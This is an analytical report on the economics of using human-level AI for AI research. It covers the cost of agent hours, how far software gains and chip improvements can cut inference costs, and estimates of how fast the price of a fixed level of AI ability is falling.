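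With a one-in-ten chance of success, each buyer could afford a tenth of these hours. Other limits would also apply. The fund would gain less if its competitors bought the same analysis. The drug company might have to wait for laboratory work and clinical trials, however fast the AI worked. Banks would have to fix the weaknesses the AI found. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks of use by outside organisations, and that repairing flaws, rather than finding them, then became the bottleneck. Chip design looks like the best case of the four, because most of the work is done on computers and mistakes are very expensive.

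Whether a company should sell to such buyers depends on how much it spends on computing itself. If it spends $10 billion, the hypothetical 1,000-hour attempt to improve a kernel earns no more than selling those hours would, assuming the company can sell the freed chips at the same 70% margin. If it spends $39 billion, as Anthropic does, the attempt frees about four times as much computing as it uses. Research would then be the better use of the hours until the company ran short of ideas that good or found a buyer willing to pay far more than the usual margin.

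#### Erdil and Barnett's argument

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that automating research is worth much less than automating ordinary work. They first noted that output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. According to official statistics, about 0.2 percentage points of that came from privately funded research. Adding publicly funded research, Erdil and Barnett put the total at about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings.

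The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an AI that can replace workers of every kind could earn a company far more outside research. A firm also keeps only part of the value of its research, because others learn from the results.

Last, they argued that by the time an AI could do all of a researcher's job, it could also do most other jobs, and companies would already have automated many of them. They judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job needed only abstract reasoning. The rest called for laboratory skills, work with other people or the management of long projects.

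The market comparison assumes that AI is cheap enough to replace ordinary workers. At the hypothetical price of $5,000 an hour, the total wage bill doesn't matter, because hardly any of it goes to people who earn thousands of dollars an hour. The only remaining buyers would be those with unusually valuable problems, including the AI company itself.

The argument that firms keep only part of the value of their research is also weaker here. A company that cuts its own computing costs saves money immediately, even if rivals later find the same method. Improvements to the model itself are easier to copy, since rivals can study what the company sells.

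Erdil and Barnett's doubts about long projects and coordination apply to AI research too, even if the medical scientist is a poor guide to it because most AI research takes place on computers. They also doubted that AI research could speed itself up for long without more chips for experiments, but that is a separate question from who gets the first costly copies.

Their argument becomes much stronger as the price falls. If human-level AI cost $40 an hour, it would be cheaper than the office worker in the invented example, and outside demand would far exceed what any research department could use. The company would then have good reason to shift chips to serving customers, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2025. It would therefore probably use human-level AI mostly internally at first, while selling some to a few rich buyers, and sell most of it to customers later.

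### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

Both companies now use AI heavily in their own research, though that AI is cheap compared with the hypothetical system. In a safety-research experiment that Anthropic published in April, agents worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 per agent-hour.

#### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September Anthropic published a prototype measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic went through Slack messages and other internal records of work and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

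Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, so the figures would be too high if the models overrated their part in the work. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, which can rise without research going any faster. If Claude led the easiest quarter of the tasks, the harder ones could still limit the speed of research.

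In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six per employee. Running them for a year would cost $1.3 trillion at the hypothetical $5,000 an hour. At $22.50 an hour, it would cost about $6 billion, or roughly 15% of Anthropic's annual computing bill at its third-quarter rate. That is a loose guess, because many agents may spend their time waiting and the $22.50 may include the cost of test runs.

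In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI R&D, and about 12% of the part that AI was driving.

#### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning an AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, had already told The Information (*Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*) that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

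Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the days-long tasks in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Two months earlier, in its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI had judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

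#### How much computing agents use at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't publish the starting or current share. Since a share can't exceed 100%, the starting share must have been 1% or less, but the current one could be 1% or 50%. Over the same six months, agent use across the company, measured in tokens, rose about 22-fold. OpenAI cautioned that neither figure measures research progress.

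Its September figures show that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. As a rough comparison, $7,000 over an eight-hour day is $875 an hour, not far below the $1,070 an hour that the average OpenAI employee cost in 2025.

Because use is so uneven, the average is probably well above the median, perhaps $4,000 a day per researcher. At that rate, a hypothetical 2,000 researchers at OpenAI would use $2 billion worth of AI in a working year. At a 70% margin, the chips might cost $600 million, or about 6% of the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research in 2025. The true share is probably lower, since OpenAI has more computing now.

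Researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Four more doublings would raise it from 6% to almost all of the research computing that OpenAI bought in 2025. Spending can't keep that pace for long unless OpenAI buys far more chips or takes them from experiments and customers. Agents started from a very small share, and OpenAI has not yet had to make that choice on a large scale.

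## Which parts of the running cost can software cut, and which wait for hardware?

A company short of chips for its AI agents can still get more work out of the chips it has. Some gains need only new software, which engineers can install within days. Others need a newly trained model, and the rest need better chips, which take years to arrive. How far AI researchers could cut the cost of running AI depends on how large the software gains are before they run out.

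### The four numbers behind the cost of a task

Four numbers determine what a task costs:

*cost per task = tokens per task × computation per token ÷ (share of peak speed used × peak computation per dollar)*

Tokens per task includes both the text a model reads and the text it writes. Computation is measured in arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's peak speed is how many operations it could do each second if it never had to wait. Chips in real use fall well short of their peak speed, and the third number is the share of it they reach.

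In the invented example, suppose an hour of AI work takes 500 million tokens at 10 trillion operations each, or 5 × 10²¹ operations. If a dollar buys 10¹⁹ operations at peak speed and the company uses 10% of the peak, each dollar buys 10¹⁸ useful operations and the hour costs $5,000.

The peak figure is roughly realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the chips companies bought at the end of 2025 could do about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar of their price. An operation on 4-bit numbers counts as four bit-operations, so a dollar's worth of chip could do about 4 × 10¹⁹ of these operations in four years. Companies also have to pay for servers, buildings and electricity, which lowers the figure to nearer 10¹⁹.

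Software can reduce the number of tokens and the operations per token, and it can raise the share of peak speed that chips reach. Halving the first two and doubling the third would cut the cost to an eighth. The fourth factor, the hardware cost per operation at peak speed, depends mostly on which chips a company can buy and at what price.

### Why chips wait for memory

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. They don't fit on the processor itself, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, so the processor has to fetch them before it can use them. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can fetch per second.

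When a request arrives, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. It fetches each weight once, uses it for every token in the prompt, and saves the results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Because each new token depends on the one before, the chip has to fetch the weights and the cache again for every token, and it does very little arithmetic with them each time.

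Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates timings for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can fetch 576 terabytes a second from memory, so fetching all the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds. An 8,000-token prompt needs one fetch and about one millisecond of arithmetic, so the two take about the same time. A 1,000-token answer needs a thousand fetches, which take 868 milliseconds, but only about half a millisecond of arithmetic. If the rack served a single user, its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99.9% of the time while it wrote the answer.

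Engineers describe this limit with the "roofline" formula, which *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) sets out:

*achievable speed = the lower of (peak speed) and (operations per byte fetched × memory bandwidth)*

Epoch AI's rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and to stay fully busy it must do about 1,250 operations for every byte it fetches. Epoch AI's timings imply that it does about 1,400 per byte while reading the prompt and fewer than one while writing the answer for a single user. The ratio between the two stages varies with the model and the number of users. *FengHuang* (2025) puts it at roughly 100x for Qwen3, another open model.

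Chips' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than their memory speed. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Models that reason step by step before answering make this gap a bigger problem because they write many more tokens.

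### Fewer tokens per task

#### Agent tooling

An AI agent runs inside ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, passes it the results of its tools and controls how much of its history is kept. Improving this software can save tokens without any change to the model. *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. When OpenAI changed how GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and managed its context, the model's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as many tokens.

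OpenAI picked this example, and the earlier set-up may have suited the puzzles unusually badly, so other work would probably gain less. Some of OpenAI's changes for everyday use are simple. Its agent software now shows the model a tool's description only when needed, and cuts off a tool's output at 10,000 tokens unless the model requests a different limit.

#### Shorter reasoning

A developer can also train a model to reach the same answer in fewer steps. Anthropic did this between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Epoch AI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December.

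That is almost nine times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. There can be a tradeoff between using fewer tokens and making each one cheaper, since a larger model may need fewer steps but more computation per step.

#### Reuse of stored context

An agent resends its whole history to the model at every step. If a task takes 30 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, chips that reprocess the full history each time process 930,000 tokens in total. If they keep the key-value cache between steps, they process only the 60,000 new ones, about 15 times fewer.

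The cache can be reused only up to the first token that has changed. OpenAI's software therefore adds new messages at the end of the history and always lists the tools in the same order. OpenAI says its reuse rates are high but doesn't publish them.

Reusing stored context helps most for agents with long histories. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's main generation in 2025, could write 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if every prompt had 8,000 new tokens, but only 500 million if every prompt had 128,000. Reuse removes most of the work of processing the prompt, but a long history still adds work because the chip has to fetch the stored context from memory for every token it writes.

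### Less computation per token

#### Distillation

Companies rarely publish how much they save by distilling an expensive model into a smaller one, but prices give a rough guide. OpenAI said its mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra matched the older GPT-5.5 on tests of ability at half the price. It then cut Terra's price by another 20%, to 40% of GPT-5.5's. Distillation may not account for all of that difference, and some of it may reflect a lower profit margin rather than a lower cost.

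Epoch AI expects distillation to have a limit, because a model below a certain size probably can't be a capable agent however a company trains it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and tend to do better on standard tests than in other work. A company that distilled its $5,000-an-hour system could get a model that passes the same tests but fails at long research projects.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

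A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. A model normally needs about two operations per token for each weight it uses, so using all of Kimi K2.6's trillion weights would take about two trillion operations per token. Epoch AI's timings imply that it uses the equivalent of about 90 billion for a prompt token, less than a twentieth as many. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all its weights could match Kimi K2.6 with fewer than a trillion.

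This design saves arithmetic but does much less for memory. A company still has to store every sub-network, and when hundreds of users share a rack, their tokens use different sub-networks, so the rack has to fetch nearly all of them. *ThAME* (2026) describes how these scattered fetches fill the bandwidth and leave the arithmetic circuits idle. Ma and Patterson conclude that the design helps training but makes models harder to run, because it needs more memory and more traffic between chips.

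#### Lower-precision numbers

A company can store each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks Kimi K2.6's weights from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes and lets chips fetch them from memory four times faster. Chips also do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers.

Not much of this gain remains. Going from 4 bits to 1 could save at most another factor of four, and the model loses accuracy as its numbers get coarser. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that chips can't keep gaining speed this way for much longer either. Popular measures of Nvidia's progress count the switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers as extra speed, which makes progress look nearly twice as fast as the paper finds.

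### More of the chip's peak speed

#### Batching

A chip can fetch a weight once and use it for many users. The next table applies Epoch AI's formulas for Kimi K2.6 on one rack, when each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The rack works on the next users' prompts while it waits for memory.

| Users at once | Seconds per round of answers | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
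|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 11,400 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 667,000 | 330 |

Up to about 870 users, the rack spends most of its time waiting for memory, so an extra user costs almost nothing. Beyond that, the rack is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic, and more users only slow everyone down.

Real tests show large gains too. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) tested small audio models on one Nvidia H100 chip. Handling requests in batches instead of one at a time raised one model's speed from about 53 tokens a second to almost 5,700, and its share of peak speed from about 0.1% to 10%. Large companies already batch requests, so they couldn't repeat this hundredfold gain today.

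*Optimus* (2026) points out that companies don't always have enough requests to fill their batches, especially at quiet times. This could also happen with the first human-level AI, if it is a very large model that only a few hundred staff can use. Few requests would share each fetch, and part of the model's high price would come from having so few users. The price would fall as use grew, without any research.

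Larger batches also make each user wait longer. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), live services usually aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, and at 100 milliseconds a chip without batching leaves its arithmetic circuits idle over 90% of the time. AIs doing research overnight could accept slower answers to allow fuller batches, but the company would then lose some of the speed that makes an AI worth more than a person on urgent jobs. OpenAI's prices reflect the value of speed, since GPT-5.6 Sol's fast mode costs twice as much for up to 2.5 times the speed.

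#### Speculative decoding

A small draft model can guess the next few tokens, and the main model can then check them all at once. The chip fetches the main model's weights once for the whole group instead of once per token, so the main model produces several tokens per fetch if the guesses are right.

Epoch AI estimates that the best versions of speculative decoding triple the speed of decoding but don't speed up the processing of the prompt, which makes the overall gain 1.6 to 2 times. Most large providers probably use the technique already, so further gains would come mainly from better draft models. OpenAI tried hundreds of variants of the draft model for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%.

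Speculative decoding and batching both use arithmetic circuits that would otherwise sit idle. If large batches already keep those circuits busy, checking speculative decoding's guesses adds to their workload, so the combined gain is less than the product of the two separate gains.

Diffusion models go further and produce a whole block of tokens at a time. They use more of the chip's arithmetic capacity, though some of the tokens they compute are wasted. A company would have to train a new main model to use the method.

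#### Load balancing and faster kernels

A company with many data centres has to decide which machine handles each request. OpenAI considers location, free capacity, the type of chip, the length of the context and whether a machine already has the relevant cache. It reports that better balancing "dramatically reduced" the cost of running its models, but gives no number. If half of a company's machines were busy 90% of the time and the other half 50%, perfect balancing could raise output by a factor of at most 1.4.

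Engineers can also rewrite kernels to do less unnecessary work and move less data. OpenAI's 20% cut in serving costs means the same money buys 1.25 times as much output. OpenAI also tunes batch sizes and how it splits a model across chips separately for each kind of request.

### What a company can install without training a model

| Change | Published or calculated gain | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
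| Better agent tooling | A sixth of the tokens on one set of puzzles | Software update |
| Shorter reasoning | Almost 9x fewer tokens on FrontierMath, at a third of the cost | New training |
| Reuse of stored context | 15x fewer prompt tokens in the invented 30-step task | Software update |
| Distillation | No separate figure; Terra is 2.5x cheaper than GPT-5.5 | Training a smaller model |
| Mixture-of-experts design | Up to 20x less arithmetic, but little less memory traffic | A new model from scratch |
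| Lower-precision numbers | 4x less data, going from 16 bits to 4 | Converting the model, and often more training to keep it accurate |
| Batching | About 100x compared with one request at a time | Software, already in wide use |
| Speculative decoding | 1.6–2x overall | Training a small draft model |
| Load balancing | No figure | Software update |
| Faster kernels | 20% lower serving cost at OpenAI | Software update, after testing |

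Engineers can install the software updates in days once they have written and tested them. Testing matters because a faulty kernel can change a model's answers without causing an obvious error. OpenAI built a tool to check the arithmetic of the kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote.

A new training run takes weeks or months, and the company has to test the new model before replacing the old one. Training experiments also use chips that could otherwise run copies of the expensive AI.

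### How far software can go

A kernel that uses 50% of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 tests of an earlier Kimi model on Nvidia chips. The chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. Perfect software would therefore make arithmetic about 1.5 times faster and memory about 3.3 times faster. Some of the memory bandwidth goes unused while chips send data to one another, and no kernel can remove that delay entirely.

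Measuring how close a chip is to its limit is hard. Nvidia's standard "utilisation" counter can show a chip as busy when it is doing little useful work, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), which uses eight different measures instead. An engineer who sees 90% on the counter might wrongly conclude that there is nothing left to gain.

Savings are also limited when only one part of a cost falls. Suppose that $3,000 of the hypothetical $5,000 hour pays for arithmetic and $2,000 for time spent waiting for memory. If researchers make the arithmetic three times cheaper, the hour still costs $3,000, only 1.7 times less than before. Even free arithmetic would leave a cost of $2,000. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. After the threefold improvement, memory makes up two-thirds of the cost, so researchers have to turn to a different and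 perhaps harder problem.

The limit is even stricter when a chip does arithmetic and fetches data at the same time, because the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. With 100 users in the batching table, fetching data is slower, so a kernel that halved the arithmetic would save no time. With 2,000 users, the same kernel would make the rack 1.6 times faster, and memory would then be the limit.

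### Better chips

#### Price and performance

Chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (uncertainty range 36% to 66%), according to Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and prices. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as companies switched to Blackwell chips.

These figures use each chip's peak speed, so they miss improvements in memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index measures how many agents a chip could serve at once if each had 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones to process. By this measure, the world's AI chips could do 4.6 times as much agent work in mid-2026 as a year earlier (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), while their peak speed on 8-bit numbers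 grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work.

That was probably an unusually good year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language article on the index, reports that Nvidia's GB300 chip scores 8 times as high as the older H200. Nvidia's next chip, the Vera Rubin VR200, scores only about 2.2 times as high as the GB300. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 ran at only about half the speed predicted from the index. Better software might close part of that gap, because the index doesn't account for how mature a chip's software is.

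Running costs also depend on which chips a company uses. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times as much peak performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025, partly because Google designs the chip itself and pays its manufacturing partners, whereas other companies pay Nvidia's high profit margin. An AI company that designed its own chips could save some of that margin.

#### Memory prices

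High-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to data that Epoch AI published in May 2026. The processor accounted for 13%, and the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory for 15%. The memory share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in the cost estimates all push it the same way. These figures cover only the chip's components, not servers, networks or buildings.

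If AI helped engineers design a processor that cost 30% less to make, the total cost of the chip's parts would fall by just 4%. Memory offers a bigger saving, but Ma and Patterson report that high-bandwidth memory became 1.35 times more expensive from 2023 to 2025, per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory, by contrast, roughly halved from 2022 to 2025. Memory chip density is also improving more slowly. The latest fourfold increase will take more than ten years, while earlier ones took three to six.

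Memory is scarce as well as expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the shortage moved from packaging in late 2024 to memory in 2025. All three big memory makers have effectively sold out, and the shortage should last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. The next shortage may be in the most advanced processors, because Nvidia's new chips compete with phones and computers for the same factories.

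Software that reduces memory use is therefore worth more than the arithmetic it saves. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights frees three-quarters of the memory they occupy, and the company can use that space for longer contexts or more users.

#### Electricity

A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Over five years, running costs come to $4.5 billion, about a tenth of the total. Even if all of that were electricity, halving it would cut the total by only about 5%.

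Electricity matters more as a limit on how many chips a company can switch on. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, discussed processors, memory and power, and expected power to be the least troublesome of the three in the United States. He also argued that an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, was worth more than it had been three years earlier. When chips are scarce, better chip designs don't necessarily make computing cheaper to rent.

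#### From design to mass production

A new chip takes years of design, test production and repairs to the design, and once it is on sale, companies take about a year to switch to it. By Epoch AI's sales estimates, Blackwell chips rose from about 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 to about 79% a year later. Memory improves on a similar timetable. Ma and Patterson list six generations of high-bandwidth memory between 2013 and 2026, or one every two to three years.

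AI could speed up the parts of this process done on computers, such as laying out circuits and searching a design for mistakes. It could also write kernels for a new chip before the first one arrives, so the chip starts closer to its peak speed. AI would help much less with a shortage of factory space, since new production lines need buildings, machines and time to reach good quality.

Suppose a chip takes three years from first design to mass production, and design and checking take half of that. If AI halved the time for design and checking, the chip would arrive nine months sooner. For chip progress to stay a third faster, every later generation of chips, and of the memory that goes with them, would have to arrive sooner too.

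AI could also help engineers find chip designs better suited to decoding. One approach uses more of a chip's power for memory bandwidth and less for arithmetic, which *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) argues produces more tokens per watt. Groq and Cerebras tried to keep the whole model in fast on-chip memory, but models outgrew it and both had to add external memory. Ma and Patterson suggest stacking flash memory, the kind in phones, to hold about ten times as much data as high-bandwidth memory at a similar reading speed. Flash wears out when a chip writes to it often, so it could hold the weights but not the constantly changing cache. Such designs could cut costs substantially, but manufacturers would have to build the parts first.

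### The invented example after a round of software gains

If the company's researchers, human and AI, cut the tokens per task by a factor of 2.5, cut the computation per token by a factor of 3, and doubled the chips' utilization from 10% to 20% of peak speed, an hour of human-level work would take 200 million tokens at 3.3 trillion operations each. Its cost would fall 15-fold, from $5,000 to $333.

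None of these gains is far beyond the published ones. OpenAI's faster kernels and better draft model would together give a factor of about 1.4 if the two gains are independent, so the company would need another factor of about 1.4 from load balancing or tuning to double its chip utilization. The threefold cut in computation is harder, because it would probably need a new, smaller model that is just as good at research.

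At $333 an hour, AI is cheaper than the company's $500 researcher, so the 10x gap has closed. It still costs 6.7 times as much as the $50 office worker. If software brought no further savings and chips kept improving at 49% a year, hardware would take about 4.8 years to close the remaining gap. At the ends of the uncertainty range, it would take 6.2 years at 36% a year and 3.7 years at 66%.

The 15x estimate may be too high because it assumes that a threefold cut in computation makes each token three times cheaper. If $2,000 of the original $5,000 hourly cost comes from waiting on memory, and only the cost of arithmetic falls, each token becomes only 1.7 times cheaper. The total reduction is then 8.3x, and an hour costs $600. The AI still costs more than the researcher, and improvements in chips would take about 6.2 years to bring its cost down to the office worker's wage. Researchers would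 do better to look for savings that also reduce memory traffic, such as using a smaller model or storing numbers in fewer bits.

Hardware could also improve faster than 49% a year. If the agent work done per unit of peak speed kept growing 1.8-fold a year while the price of peak speed kept falling, the cost of agent work would fall about 2.6-fold a year and close the 6.7x gap in two years. That pace is unlikely to last, given the modest step from GB300 to Vera Rubin.

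The bigger uncertainty is whether software would stop after a single 15x gain. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls 5x to 10x a year. Chips supply only about 1.5x of that, so most of the fall must come from better models, better software or lower profit margins. If that pace continued, the remaining 6.7x reduction would take about a year.

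## How fast has the cost of a fixed level of ability been falling?

Epoch AI estimates that the price customers pay to reach a fixed test score falls 5x to 10x a year. Other estimates range from less than 2x to 900x a year, mostly because researchers measured different things. For human-level AI, a 100x cost gap would take almost seven years to close at 2x a year, but only two years at 10x.

### Token prices, task prices and costs

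AI companies usually charge by the token, so the price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. The provider's cost is what it spends on computing to produce those tokens.

Suppose a task takes 2 million tokens at $10 per million, so the customer pays $20. If the provider's margin is 70%, its computing cost is $6. A newer model that charges half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens raises the price of the task to $30. If the provider instead keeps the old model and accepts a 40% margin, the price falls to $10 while its computing cost stays at $6.

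The hypothetical $5,000 per hour is the company's own cost, so a price cut that only narrows its margin doesn't reduce it. But OpenAI's compute margin doubled between January 2024 and October 2025, so if it sold the same mix of products throughout, its costs fell further than its prices.

### Prices per token

Early token prices fell very quickly. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19x a year. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9x and 900x a year on six benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), depending on the score to be matched. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40x a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure that they would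 last.

Token prices are a poor guide to task prices when newer models reason at length before answering. Epoch AI has acknowledged that its token-price data don't account for this.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall across the whole market. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and estimated models' ability from their scores on 64 benchmarks. Prices of individual models fell only 7% a year, because companies rarely reprice a model after releasing it. Progress comes through new models, which tend to cost about as much as the ones they beat. Adjusted for ability, the price of a token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in Zhu's price data, which can be a month after their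 release. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026.

This average gives every model the same weight, including models that hardly anyone uses. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu estimated that prices fell about 7x a year with equal weights and 21x when popular models counted for more. However, the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability fell by only 1.6x to 2.3x a year, depending on the level. The usage sample is small and all these estimates are uncertain, so the recent trend in token prices is unclear.

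### Prices per task

Epoch AI made its 5x to 10x estimate in February 2026, in reply to a later post by Toby Ord, who argued that high running costs would persist. He thought that reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on problems, helped mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so companies would have to pay for those outputs every time they used the model.

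Ord also thought reinforcement learning was an inefficient way to improve a model. He compared two charts of maths test scores that OpenAI published with its o1 model. With 100 times more inference, the score rose from around 20% to around 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose from around 33% to around 66%, about half as much. By that measure, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

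Epoch AI agreed that the first users of a new ability may pay a lot. But Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out, so his data couldn't show how cheap each level of ability became later. Epoch AI also doubted the 10,000x figure, because OpenAI's charts had few points and no numbers on the computing axis. In another paper, a better training method more than doubled the gain from extra reinforcement learning.

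Epoch AI's own evidence was that the cost of a fixed level of ability on FrontierMath fell about 3x in the eight months between o4-mini and GPT-5.2, which is about 5x a year. This compares one pair of models on one test, and Epoch AI described its wider 5x to 10x range as very rough.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used more data in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

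| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x |

The software estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that cost did not fall. This uncertainty matters because fixing software is more like AI research than answering exam questions is.

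The price fell 31x a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7x a year among those with the lowest. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Ord was therefore right that the newest abilities were getting more expensive to use, even as each older level got cheaper.

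In a September 2026 report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated a faster fall of about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year, since 2023. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese-language article on the report, they tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of maths, science and puzzle games, taking into account how many tokens each model used. Costs fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on the games (roughly 7x to 9x a year) and by 50% to 52% a quarter on the maths (roughly 16x to 19x a year).

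Zhu also tried to measure the price per task, but couldn't tell whether it was rising or falling. Depending on the method and months used, Zhu estimated that the price rose by 36% or 120% a year or fell by 38%, and the interval around each estimate included no change. Zhu withdrew a per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so they can't be used to confirm or refute the 13x figure.

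### One score from 2025 to 2026

Emberson and Roodman's report gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test. An o3 model that OpenAI released in January 2025 answered 81% of the questions correctly at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. The cost fell roughly 90x a year, far above the average of 13x.

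Some of this fall may come from OpenAI accepting a lower margin. Three weeks after releasing Luna, OpenAI cut its price from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. Willison pointed out that the old price was the same as that of Anthropic's cheapest current model. OpenAI gave figures for the savings from faster kernels and a better draft model, but together these account for a factor of about 1.4 at most, compared with the fivefold price cut. Load balancing and unpublished savings may explain some of the rest. But OpenAI cut the price of its mid-sized model, Terra, by only 20%, which is about what the kernel savings alone would allow.

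Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the cut to making its systems more efficient, and adds that cheaper Chinese models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Emberson and Roodman probably used the lower price, given the date of their report. If so, the price cut accounts for a factor of up to five in the fall. Without the cut, the fall would still be about 145-fold, or 30x a year.

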